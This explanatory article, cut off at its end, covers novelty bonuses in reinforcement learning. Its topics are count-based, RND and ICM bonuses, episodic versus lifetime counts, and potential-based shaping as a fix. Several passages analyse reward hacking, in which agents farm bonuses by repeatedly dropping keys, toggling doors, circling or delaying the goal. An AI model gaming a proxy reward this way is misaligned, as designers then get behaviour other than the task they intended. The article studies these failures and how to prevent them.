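# When novelty bonuses distract reinforcement learning agents from their task

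## What novelty bonuses are and why agents need them

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. A novelty bonus is an extra reward, added to the task's own, that is larger for situations the agent has rarely encountered. Designers add it because many tasks give reward so rarely that an agent acting at random would almost never find any. But an agent can also earn the bonus through actions that do nothing for the task, such as dropping a key and picking it up again, or opening and closing a door. Researchers disagree about whether the fault lies in the altered reward, the measure of novelty, the balance between bonus and task, or the whole idea of novelty as a goal.

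At each step the agent is in a state, which is the current situation of its world, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview, defines the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Experience usually comes in episodes, each running from a fresh start to success, failure or a time limit. Most methods also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value of a state is the discounted reward an agent can expect from there onward.

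The task reward, often called the extrinsic reward in papers, is the reward for doing what the designer wants. An intrinsic reward is any reward that the designer adds to guide learning but that does not measure success at the task. Novelty bonuses are one kind of intrinsic reward.

### A task that random action rarely solves

Much of the research on novelty bonuses uses MiniGrid, an open-source collection of small grid worlds. The running example here is one of its tasks, DoorKey, in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a green goal square on the far side. *BabyAI* (2018), a language-learning platform built on MiniGrid, specifies that a tile holds at most one object and that the agent can stand only on an empty tile or in an open doorway. The agent therefore has to unlock the door to reach the goal.

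The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which operates the door) and done. The Farama Foundation's official *Door Key* page marks "drop" and "done" as unused because no solution needs them, but both remain in the action set, so an agent holding the key can put it down. The documentation of EnvPool, a library for running many environments at once, also lists "drop an object" among the standard actions that most MiniGrid tasks expose.

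The agent receives only a partial view. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a patch of 7 × 7 tiles, with three numbers per tile for the type of object, its colour and its status. A door's status can be open, closed or locked, so the same doorway can produce several observations.

The task reward for reaching the goal at step t, with a limit of T steps, is

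1 − 0.9 t/T

and failure pays 0. An agent that needs half the allowed time gets 0.55, and one that arrives at the last moment gets 0.1. Picking up the key pays nothing, and neither does unlocking the door.

Researchers call a reward like this sparse. Suppose the shortest solution takes 20 actions. An agent choosing uniformly among seven actions would produce that sequence once in 7^20 tries, or about 8 × 10^16. Many longer sequences also reach the goal, so the real odds are far better, but they are still poor. Kayal and colleagues measured how long the first success takes on the 16 × 16 version of the task with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that runs the current policy, makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far each update can move the policy. On average, PPO first reached the goal after about 1.24 million steps, compared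 with about 15,000 in an empty room of the same size. Until that first success, every reward is zero, so nothing in the data separates a good action from a bad one.

A novelty bonus fills the silence. The agent trains on a combined reward,

r = r_task + β · r_bonus

where the bonus coefficient β sets how much the bonus weighs against the task. The simplest bonus counts visits. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, then

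r_bonus = 1/√N(s)

so a first visit pays 1, the fourth pays 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1.

Kayal and colleagues added this bonus to PPO with β = 0.005, counting observations. On DoorKey, the first success came after about 0.50 million steps and the third after 0.78 million, compared with 3.19 million without the bonus. These averages are weak evidence on their own because they come from five runs with a very wide spread (for the count agent's first success, the standard deviation is larger than the mean). The learning curves over 40 million steps are more convincing because the count agent ended with the highest return on this task, while plain PPO struggled to solve it. In the empty room, the bonus did not bring the first success any sooner, since the agent could already reach the goal by chance.

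### Why a shrinking count bonus comes with a guarantee

The square root has a reason behind it. It goes back to a line of theory in which the bonus stands for something quite specific, the agent's uncertainty about value, and the central proof is by Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*. Their algorithm keeps a table. For every state s and action a it records the average reward so far, R̂(s, a), how often each next state followed, T̂(s′ | s, a), and the number of tries, n(s, a). From the table it computes a score for every pair by solving

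Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + β/√n(s, a)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

Without the last term, this is the ordinary estimate of value from the data collected. The last term, the bonus, covers the error in that estimate. An average of n samples typically misses the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so if β is large enough, the estimate plus the bonus will, with high probability, be at least the true value for every pair in the table. The agent acts as if each true value lay at the top of its error bar. Because the scores of later states feed into the scores of earlier ones, the agent will also pass through familiar states to reach a pair it has barely tried.

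The argument for the guarantee has two cases. A pair is "known" once the agent has tried it m times, where m is large enough to make the estimates for that pair accurate.

- If the agent's current plan stays almost entirely among known pairs, the value it predicts is about right. That prediction is also no lower than the best achievable value, because every score errs on the high side. So the plan is close to optimal.
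- If the plan has a fair chance of reaching a pair that is not yet known, the agent may be acting badly, but it is gathering data. This can happen only a limited number of times, since the table has a limited number of pairs and each becomes known after m tries.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of optimal on all but a bounded number of steps. The bound is polynomial in the size of the problem and, ignoring logarithmic factors, grows as |S|²|A| / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. In the proof, the bonus on known state-action pairs never reaches zero because the algorithm stops counting visits at m, but by then the bonus is too small to change the agent's behaviour much.

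How fast the bonus shrinks also matters. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a result by Kolter and Ng that no bonus capped at β/N can provide this kind of guarantee. Such a bonus fades so fast that the agent stops exploring too early.

The theorem is very loose as a practical guide. At γ = 0.99, the factor (1 − γ)⁻⁶ alone is a trillion. Strehl and Littman did not use the theorem's coefficient in their own experiments. One experiment used RiverSwim, a row of six states where drifting left earns a small reward and swimming upstream to the far end earns a huge one. With rewards scaled to a maximum of 1, the theorem would require a β above 25, but the best setting they found was 0.4. With that setting, the algorithm found the distant reward, on a problem where they report that agents exploring through occasional random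 actions fail to learn quickly.

The proof assumes a finite set of states, small enough for the agent to try every action in each one repeatedly, and a planner that solves the whole table again whenever the data change. Large problems meet neither condition. Strehl, Li and Littman (2012) describe the repeated solving as the obstacle to using such methods at scale, and propose approximations that need less computation.

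Deep reinforcement learning keeps the bonus but replaces the tables with neural networks and drops the planner. It also abandons the theorem's coefficient. Kayal and colleagues used 0.005 at γ = 0.99, which is more than 20,000 times smaller than the formula requires. In Strehl and Littman's algorithm, when the count for a state-action pair goes up, the next plan uses the smaller bonus. A PPO agent learns from bonuses it has already collected, at the values they had then, and its policy changes gradually. The theorem does not guarantee that such an agent will lose interest in a state once it has learned enough about it.

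### Lifetime and episodic counts

So far N(s) has meant a lifetime count, which runs through all of training and never resets. That makes sense if every episode takes place in the same world. But most MiniGrid tasks generate a different room for each episode, as *Rank the Episodes* (2021) notes, so a lifetime count carries over knowledge that no longer applies. An agent that has searched the top-left corner of one maze has learned little about the top-left corner of the next.

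An episodic count includes only visits in the current episode. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) compared lifetime and episodic bonuses in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*. Their agents had to cross a chain of rooms walled with lava, and the bonuses were based on visits to each (x, y) position. The lifetime bonus was 1/√N, where N was the number of visits across all episodes. The episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit in an episode and 0 after that. The researchers varied the number of different maps the agents trained on.

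| Number of maps | Average task reward, lifetime bonus | Average task reward, episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| New map every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

With no bonus, performance was close to zero. Henaff and colleagues explain the collapse in the lifetime column by saying that the agent uses up the bonus for a position while the goal is somewhere else, so it no longer has a reason to go to that position when the goal is there in a later map.

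Episodic counts can also fail to encourage exploration. Suppose a maze has several long corridors with a reward at the end of one, and each episode is just long enough to walk a single corridor. Every corridor yields the same episodic bonus in every episode, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to try a different one next time. In a fixed maze of this type, an agent with the lifetime bonus scored 0.96, while one with the episodic bonus scored 0.10.

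Choosing what to count mattered as much as choosing when to reset the counts. When Henaff and colleagues counted the game's text messages ("The door opens!") instead of positions, agents with the lifetime bonus scored 0.99 in the lava rooms even with a new map every episode, because the same messages indicate progress from one map to the next.

Resetting has a drawback that is not visible in the scores. A lifetime bonus shrinks over training, as the theory requires, but an episodic bonus returns in full at the start of each episode, however familiar the agent is with the kind of thing it sees. The thousandth key earns the same bonus as the first, so the bonus no longer measures what the agent has left to learn. Within one episode, the reset count does help keep the agent from pacing back and forth over the same states, and Henaff and colleagues report that designers of earlier methods included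 it for that purpose.

### Bonuses where states hardly ever repeat

Counting fails when the agent sees camera images or game screens, because almost every state is new and almost every count is zero. A crude fix is to hash images into a limited number of codes and count those. On an image version of DoorKey (8 × 8), Kayal and colleagues found that an agent using this method first succeeded after about 93,000 steps, compared with 31,000 for plain PPO. They attribute the delay to a code that keeps pixel detail but misses the features that matter. Three other substitutes are common in the literature.

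Bellemare and colleagues train a density model, which assigns each screen a probability based on the screens so far. If a screen has probability ρ before the model learns from it and ρ′ just after, its **pseudo-count** is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). A big increase in probability means the screen was unfamiliar, while a tiny one means the model had already trained on many like it. For a table of discrete states, the formula gives the ordinary count.

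The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), as Kayal and colleagues describe it, bases its bonus on prediction error in learned features. It first learns to compress observations into features from which a network can guess the action the agent took between two consecutive observations. This favours features that the agent's actions affect. A second network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and the bonus is the squared error of that prediction.

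Random network distillation (RND) computes a novelty bonus using two neural networks (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*). The first has random weights and is frozen, and the second is trained to reproduce the first's output on the observations the agent meets. The bonus is the squared difference between their outputs, which tends to be small for observations like those in the training data and large for unfamiliar ones. The frozen network always gives the same output for the same observation, so the prediction target has no randomness. This removes one cause of the "noisy TV" problem, in which a novelty-seeking agent keeps watching a source of endless unpredictable observations.

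All three behave like lifetime counts because their networks or models keep learning throughout training. They are also less precise than counts. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reports that RND's bonus is uneven across states before training begins, and inconsistent again after the second network has trained for a long time. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) aims to fix the same inconsistency.

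Even rough novelty bonuses made a large difference on hard games. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of trap-filled rooms where rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart, most agents before 2016 scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues used pseudo-counts to train an agent that consistently passed through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. The best RND agent often found 22 of them.

### Proxy rewards, misspecified rewards and reward hacking

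Burda and colleagues also ran RND on Montezuma's Revenge with the task reward switched off. The agent still found more than half the rooms, and its game score rose for a while because entering new rooms requires keys, which also score points. The score later fell because once picking up an object had become routine, the agent had no incentive to keep doing it.

A novelty bonus is a proxy reward, which is a reward used in place of the true goal because it is easier to measure or learn from. In DoorKey, a designer who wants the agent to reach the goal square rewards it for unfamiliar observations, hoping that the search for them will lead it through the door.

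A reward is misspecified if maximising it does not produce what the designer wants. A proxy can be imperfect without being misspecified. If β is small enough that finishing DoorKey always earns more than lingering in it, the policy with the highest combined reward still finishes. If lingering earns more, the combined reward is misspecified, and a better learning algorithm will only make the agent linger more reliably.

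An agent can score highly on a proxy reward at the expense of the true goal, which is called reward hacking. Burda and colleagues foresaw a case of this while designing their agent. If the agent's count of game points had carried on past each "game over", the agent could have learned to collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. They therefore counted points only within each game and let only the bonus carry over to the next.

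## How a bonus comes to pay for dropping keys and toggling doors

The following illustration applies the rules of DoorKey to a made-up room and adds up the count bonus that different behaviours would earn. No agent learns in it, so the sums show which behaviours the combined reward favours, but a trained agent may behave differently.

### Most of a room's states involve moved objects

In a locked room of 12 cells with a key on the floor, the agent can stand on only 11 cells because the key blocks its own. The agent can face four ways in each cell, so if it never touches the key, it can see only 11 × 4 = 44 states.

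Once the agent holds the key, all 12 cells are free, which gives 12 × 4 = 48 states. If it can also put the key down anywhere, the key has 12 possible cells, and for each of them the agent has 11 cells and four directions: 12 × 11 × 4 = 528. The total is 576, about 13 times the original 44. A door that opens and closes doubles this to 1,152, since every arrangement of agent and key now comes in two versions. (The doorway and the room beyond would add still more.)

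So the agent can reach only 44 of the 1,152 states by walking. To reach the other 96%, it must move the key or operate the door, so a bonus for unfamiliar states in such a room mostly rewards rearranging objects. A second key of another colour would multiply the number of states by 11 again.

Designers partly want the bonus to reward handling objects, because an agent that never handles the key cannot solve the task. *RIDE* (2020) introduced a bonus for actions that cause a large change in learned features, and measured the bonus for each kind of action in a maze with locked doors and with keys hidden in boxes. Opening a door, picking up a key and dropping one all received much larger bonuses than moving or turning. Dropping a key can be useful in that maze, because the agent sometimes has to drop one object to pick up another. But the bonus rewards a large change whether or not it helps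 with the task.

### Finishing against farming

DoorKey's 8 × 8 version has a limit of 640 steps, and Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found shortest solutions of 9 to 26 steps across 200 layouts. Suppose the agent gets β/√N at each step, where N is the episodic count of the state it arrives in. If it finishes at step 20 and every state on the way is new, it earns

1 − 0.9 × 20/640 + 20β = 0.972 + 20β

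An agent that never finishes has 640 steps in which to collect bonuses. The simplest way is to alternate between two states, for instance by dropping the key and picking it up again. Each state then gets 320 visits, and the income is

2β (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√320) ≈ 68.7β

Repeating a cycle because each round earns a bonus is called farming. The agent could earn the same bonus without the key by turning left and then right on the spot, which also alternates between two states.

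The agent could in principle reach a new state at every step by carrying the key around, dropping it in different cells and working the door, which would earn it 640β. This is an upper bound because it requires a route that never repeats a state, but the room's 1,152 states are more than enough for 640 steps. An agent that leaves the key alone can reach only 44 states, so it can earn at most 277β over the same 640 steps, even if it spreads its visits evenly.

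The break-even coefficient is the β at which never finishing gives the agent the same total reward as finishing at step 20. If the agent cycles between two states, 0.972 + 20β = 68.7β, so β = 0.972/48.7, or about 0.020. If it reaches a new state at every step, β = 0.972/620, or about 0.0016.

| Behaviour for 640 steps | Bonus income | Break-even β, no discount | Break-even β, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
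| Alternate between two states | 68.7β | 0.020 | 0.19 |
| Spread visits evenly over the 44 states with the key untouched | 277β | 0.0038 | 0.015 |
| Reach a new state at every step | 640β | 0.0016 | 0.0098 |

The last column discounts rewards, as most agents do. The figure of 0.0098 comes from comparing two choices for an agent one step from the goal square. Stepping onto the goal gives an immediate reward of 0.972 + β. Turning back to look for new states gives β at each of the 620 remaining steps, which is worth about 99.8β at γ = 0.99, compared with 620β undiscounted. The two choices are worth the same at β = 0.972/98.8 ≈ 0.0098, about six times the undiscounted figure.

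Discounting weakens the two-state cycle much more. Its total bonus falls from 68.7β to 22.4β, barely above the 18.2β that the solver collects on its way to the goal. With a discount of 0.99, the agent therefore has little incentive to repeat the same two states, and the main concern is endless rearrangement.

Some coefficients used in practice are below all these thresholds. Metoyer's episodic novelty bonus used β = 0.001, so a full episode of new states would give 0.64, while finishing at step 20 gives 0.992. The thresholds apply only to bonuses that start at 1, and other bonuses have quite different scales. In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) settled on a β of 0.000003 for one bonus and 0.03 for another on tasks built on the video game Doom.

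An agent can also farm first and finish later. If it reaches a new state at every step and enters the goal at step t, it earns

1 − 0.9t/640 + βt

Each step of delay reduces the task reward by 0.0014 and adds a bonus of β. Without discounting, if β is above 0.0014, the agent therefore gets the highest total reward by waiting until step 640 to reach the goal, when the task reward is 0.1. Such an agent would succeed in every episode, so a designer who looked only at the success rate would not notice the delay.

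### Why the balance tilts against the goal

Entering the goal square ends the episode, so the agent gives up whatever the remaining steps would have paid. This loss comes from how the algorithm adds up rewards. In 640 steps, an agent that always finished in 20 would play 32 episodes. With the counts reset each time, it would collect

32 × (0.972 + 20β) = 31.1 + 640β

That is as much bonus as the most inventive bonus-farming agent gets, plus 31.1 in task reward. But an episode's return counts only what the agent earns in that episode, so the bonuses available in the next 31 episodes give it no reason to finish this one. Burda and colleagues removed this particular penalty on finishing by letting their bonus carry over past "game over".

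The problem is worse with an episodic count, because each reset lets the agent earn the full 640β again. The break-even coefficients therefore stay the same throughout training.

At the start of training, the bonus is the only reward in the data. A break-even coefficient compares the bonus with the task reward, but an agent that has never reached the goal has experienced only the bonus. A small β gives little protection at this stage because there is no task reward to outweigh the bonus. Many versions of PPO, including Metoyer's, also rescale their estimates of how much better each action did than expected, so that every batch has the same spread. If the bonus is the only reward in a batch, this rescaling largely cancels β, and the policy shifts towards novelty about as strongly when β is 0.001 as when it is 1.

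The harm from that early push depends on the room. In DoorKey, handling the key is part of the solution, and an agent that has learned to carry it everywhere will eventually face the door while holding it. In a room where the movable object is a decoy, the same push does nothing to help the agent complete its task.

### Lifetime counts fade, but slowly in a large space

With a lifetime count, the ten-thousandth visit to a state yields a bonus of 0.01β. An agent that only alternated between two states would reach that count in each state after about 31 episodes, and its next full episode would yield a total bonus of about 6.3β instead of 68.7β.

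This helps explain how a coefficient far above the thresholds in the table can still work. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) gave PPO agents a lifetime count bonus on the same 8 × 8 task with γ = 0.99. They set β to 1, about a hundred times the discounted break-even for new states. The agents still learned the task, with a return of around 0.95, and learned it sooner than agents without a bonus, which failed in two of ten runs. The researchers had tuned β by hand for each map, so this value was selected because it worked.

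The bonus takes much longer to fade across a large set of states than in a small cycle. If the agent spread its visits evenly over all 1,152 states of the example room, the bonus would fall to 0.01β only after 11.5 million steps. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues trained for 20.48 million steps. A lifetime count therefore quickly removes the incentive to repeat the two-state cycle, but rearranging keys remains rewarding for a good part of training. Layouts that change every episode add still more states.

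### The answer depends on what the designer counts

All the calculations so far base the bonus on counts of the room's full state. Counting something else instead can give the same key drop a large bonus or none.

| What N counts | Dropping or picking up the key | Opening or closing the door |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's cell | Pays the same as standing still | Pays the same as standing still, but an open door leads to new cells |
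| Cell, direction and action | Pays anew for each cell and direction | Pays anew for each cell and direction |
| The agent's 7 × 7 view | Changes the view every time | Changes the view if the door is in sight |
| The full state | Changes the state | Changes the state, so old cells pay again |
| The full state plus a step counter | Pays β, like any other step | Pays β, like any other step |
| Text messages | Pays if it produces a new message | Pays if it produces a new message |

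MiniGrid includes two ready-made bonuses, both based on lifetime counts. According to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers*, PositionBonus counts only the cell the agent occupies, so the key's location does not affect the count. ActionBonus counts combinations of cell, direction and action, regardless of what the action did. In the 12-cell room it has 12 × 4 × 7 = 336 entries. The "done" action has no effect in DoorKey, but it still earns a full first-time bonus in each of the 48 combinations of cell and direction.

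Counting views falls in between. A sample scene in *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows the agent in the middle of the bottom row of its 7 × 7 view, with its own cell encoding the object it carries. Picking up or dropping a key therefore always changes the view. But the agent cannot see a key behind it, so moving that key from one hidden cell to another adds no new view. In *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions*, Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues (2022) point out that different states can look alike to an agent with a partial view. They also report that existing MiniGrid methods depended heavily on episodic counts of the true state, taken from the simulator. With such counts, the agent can earn a bonus for an arrangement it cannot see.

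Henaff and colleagues found a separate problem with doors in MiniHack, a set of tasks built on the dungeon game NetHack. One of their bonuses depended on how often the agent had seen each version of the game's symbolic map, which uses different symbols for open and closed doors. Opening a door changes the map, so the agent can collect the bonus again by walking back over cells it has already visited. Five doors allow 32 combinations of open and closed, so the agent can collect the bonus up to 32 times for the same cell. The bonus worked when the doors between rooms started open and failed when they started closed.

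Counting too many details of the observation can also make the bonus uninformative. The full MiniHack observation includes a step counter, so no observation repeats within an episode and N is always 1. Every action then earns β, including doing nothing, so the bonus cannot steer the agent towards any part of the room. It only rewards longer episodes, and in DoorKey the agent prolongs an episode by staying away from the goal.

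Designers can also reward events directly. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) defines four such events for MiniGrid: a new view, a pick-up, a drop and a toggle. Closing a door and opening it again both count as toggles. Whether this encourages an agent to toggle a door repeatedly for the bonus depends on how much reward the second toggle earns.

### Cycles, fresh but useless states, and noise

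Task-irrelevant exploration is behaviour that earns a novelty bonus but brings the agent no closer to the task reward. The term covers three situations that need different remedies.

An agent gains from cycling through the same few states only if repeat visits earn a bonus. The worst case is a bonus that never shrinks. When Metoyer gave a fixed bonus per event, agents repeated the event to collect it in all 20 runs, with about 297 pick-ups per episode out of a possible 320. Under a 1/√N bonus, the cycle earns less with each repetition. Some methods, such as NovelD, give a bonus only for the first visit to a state in each episode. If the example used such a rule, alternating between two states would earn 2β in total.

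That rule doesn't help when the agent can keep reaching new states without making progress on its task. Putting a key down in a new cell counts as a first visit, and 640 new states still earn a total bonus of 640β. Henaff and colleagues found this problem in MiniHack tasks with 78 actions, many of them useless for the task. Trying to pay a shopkeeper who is not there produces a message, and so does fighting when no enemy is near ("You attack thin air."). An agent rewarded for new messages learned to run through many such actions, none of which changed the underlying state of the game. They saw similar behaviour with their own method, which did not count messages, and suspected that its learned features had kept the message text because it helps to predict the agent's actions. They removed the useless actions from the tasks and left the problem to later research.

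A more exact measure of novelty does not necessarily help in this second situation. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) includes an agent that received a bonus for the area it covered, which the simulator measured without error. In a level where the task was to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, this agent did slightly worse than the others. Video showed it sometimes running around too much, covering ground that really was new but missing objects. The effect was small, probably because this level gives frequent task rewards that compete strongly with the bonus.

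When novelty comes from noise, the environment produces it and the agent only has to stay near the source. MiniGrid has a task in which balls move around the room, and *Beyond Surprise* (2023) warns that an agent seeking surprise may chase them instead of heading for the goal. The noisy TV is the standard example of this problem.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that maximising a count bonus can also lead an agent to choose noise. In their example, a machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off, or play with the display, which keeps producing random digits and colours by a rule known in advance. The bonus is 1/√(N + 1), where N is how often the observation has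 already appeared. For any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection. The reason is the same as in the 12-cell room, where visiting 44 states earns a larger total bonus than visiting two. The bonus shrinks as an observation repeats, and nearly all observations after the inspection are identical, while the active display produces more distinct ones.

A bonus based on counts over a handful of labels shrinks with repeated visits, but one based on prediction error may not. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that when outcomes are noisy, prediction-error bonuses fail to separate what the agent has yet to learn from what is random. The result of dropping a key is certain, so a network that predicts the next observation can learn it, after which the error and the bonus are close to zero wherever the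 key lands. On random digits, the error never goes away. A prediction bonus can therefore stop rewarding the agent for dropping the key while still rewarding it for watching the television. A first-visit count soon runs out of new labels on a four-label display but continues to reward the agent for dropping the key.

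## The view that the bonus changes the goal and must be made policy-invariant

On this view, when an agent keeps moving the key around because β is too large, the designer made the mistake by replacing the task with a different goal, and the agent did not fail to learn.

A smaller β could fix this, but the break-even values depend on how many states the agent can reach and how short the solution is, and a designer who knew both would have little need for a bonus. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) add that lowering the coefficient until the bad behaviour stops may make the bonus less useful and guarantees nothing in general. They instead want policy invariance, meaning that the added reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, however large that reward is.

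### Agents that farmed a reward for progress

The problem is older than deep reinforcement learning. In reward shaping, the designer rewards the agent for steps in the right direction as well as for success. Randløv and Alstrøm tried this in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) with an agent that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because on each lap it received reward while heading towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

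Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, discuss a soccer-playing robot that was rewarded for touching the ball. It learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it again and again. A player has to reach the ball to score, but the robot kept earning the reward after the first touch.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle's problem to four positions in a row, with a goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If every move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, a forward move gives 2 in total and a backward move still gives −1, so moving forward and then back earns 1. Without discounting, an agent collects more reward by moving back and forth forever than by going to the goal.

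Klassen fixes this by giving the four positions the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adding the change in value to the reward for each move. A forward move still earns a net reward of 2, but a backward move now earns −4. A round trip therefore totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

### The theorem and why it holds

Ng and colleagues proved that this repair works in general. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Potential-based shaping adds

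F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round. The designer can choose Φ freely and needs to know nothing about how the environment works.

The proof is short. Take a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

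The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). The same happens to every potential in between, so the sum telescopes to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) explain in *Calculus on MDPs* that neither of these terms can favour one policy over another in a task that never ends. The agent does not choose its starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. The other term shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, which preserves the ranking of all policies, not only which one is best. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal.

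The theorem also establishes that any added reward on transitions without this form changes the optimal policy in at least one environment. Jenner and colleagues extend this result to cases where the designer already knows that certain moves are impossible, such as an agent jumping across a grid. Potential-based shaping is still the only added reward that is safe in every environment consistent with that knowledge, as long as those environments include ones where the agent can choose between the possible next states.

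This half concerns only what a designer can guarantee without knowing the environment or its task reward. Other bonuses may still be harmless in some tasks. In the example room with β = 0.001, the bonus is not potential-based, but finishing still yields a higher return than any amount of rearranging.

### A count bonus pays for going round in circles

For the undiscounted case, *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the intuition that an added reward must sum to zero around any cycle. A potential-based reward meets this condition because the agent ends each cycle at the potential where it began. Conversely, if every cycle sums to zero, all routes from one state to another add up to the same total (assuming there is a way back), and that total can serve as the potential.

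Suppose a designer sets the potential in DoorKey to 1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. The agent gets a bonus of 0.99 for picking up the key. If it drops the key on the next step, it gets a bonus of −1, which is discounted to −0.99. The two cancel, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key.

A count bonus adds β/√N to the reward for each of the two steps. Both amounts are positive however large N becomes, so their sum is always positive. The bonus therefore fails Parr's test on every cycle in the room, including dropping the key and turning left and right on the spot.

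Discounting complicates the test slightly. In a task that never ends, a constant bonus of c per step is harmless because it raises the return of every policy equally. A constant potential of −c/(1 − γ) produces exactly this bonus. But DoorKey ends when the agent reaches the goal, so even a constant bonus rewards the agent for delaying.

### Bonuses that depend on the past, and episodes that end

The theorem covers added rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. A count bonus also depends on what the agent did earlier. It shrinks each time the agent repeats the same pick-up in the same cell, whereas a fixed function of the state would give the same value every time. RND and ICM bonuses depend on even more of the past, since they reflect everything their networks have trained on.

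Researchers partly generalized the theorem by allowing potentials to vary with the time step or the action. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) also proposed a method for turning any reward on transitions into potential form. But Forbes and colleagues report that Behboudian and colleagues (2022) proved this method preserves optimality only for the first action in a run, so later actions can be suboptimal.

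The end of an episode causes another problem, because after N steps the term γ^N Φ(s_N) does not vanish and the agent can influence which state it ends in. With the key potential above, an agent that runs out of time while holding the key keeps a small reward for it. Grześ solved this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode, whatever the final state, so that the last step cancels the remaining reward.

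### Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation repays everything at the end

Forbes and colleagues start from an identity. Let F_t be the bonus at step t, already multiplied by β, and let U_t be the discounted sum of all bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. Then

F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}

If Φ_t = −U_t, the right-hand side becomes γΦ_{t+1} − Φ_t, the potential-based form. The designer does not need to know U_t in advance, because the bonus F_t already equals this difference.

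Once a potential may depend on the agent's history, every bonus has the right form, including one that leads to farming. The identity alone therefore does not make a bonus safe; its safety also depends on how the episode ends. If the potential at the end is zero, the sum telescopes to U₀, the total bonus the agent collects, which its actions affect.

Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM) changes the final potential to −U₀/γ^N, which makes the total zero. In an episode with steps 0 to N − 1, the agent receives

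- F_t at every step before the last
- −(F₀/γ^{N−1} + F₁/γ^{N−2} + … + F_{N−2}/γ) at the last step

The agent receives its bonuses as usual, and then a single penalty cancels all of them. The penalty comes later than the bonuses, so it is discounted more. Dividing each bonus by a power of γ makes the penalty large enough to offset this extra discounting.

An optimal agent must also have no reason to seek bonuses partway through an episode. From step t onward, the bonuses still to come and their later deductions cancel out. Only the deductions for bonuses collected before t remain, and the agent can no longer change those. The best next action is therefore the same as it would be without any bonus.

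The proof assumes that a bonus does not depend on actions the agent takes after receiving it. Count-based bonuses, ICM and RND satisfy this assumption, but empowerment does not. Empowerment is an intrinsic reward for states from which the agent's actions have more influence over the future.

Because of discounting, the amount subtracted at the end to cancel the earlier bonuses can be much larger than their sum. In the example room with γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches a new state at every step and finishes at step 20 has about 21β subtracted. If it continues for all 640 steps, about 61,000β is subtracted. With β = 0.001, that is a single reward of −61 in a task whose own reward never exceeds 1.

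Forbes and colleagues point out that because novelty bonuses are always positive, the agent receives small gains throughout the episode and a big loss at the end. It may learn at first that places it reaches late, such as the goal square in DoorKey, are bad. They recommend a normalised version, which subtracts the average bonus so far, F̄, from each bonus F_t before the last step, then takes back the adjusted bonuses at the last step. This keeps both the typical bonus and the typical final deduction close to zero.

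### Generalized Reward Matching lets the designer choose when

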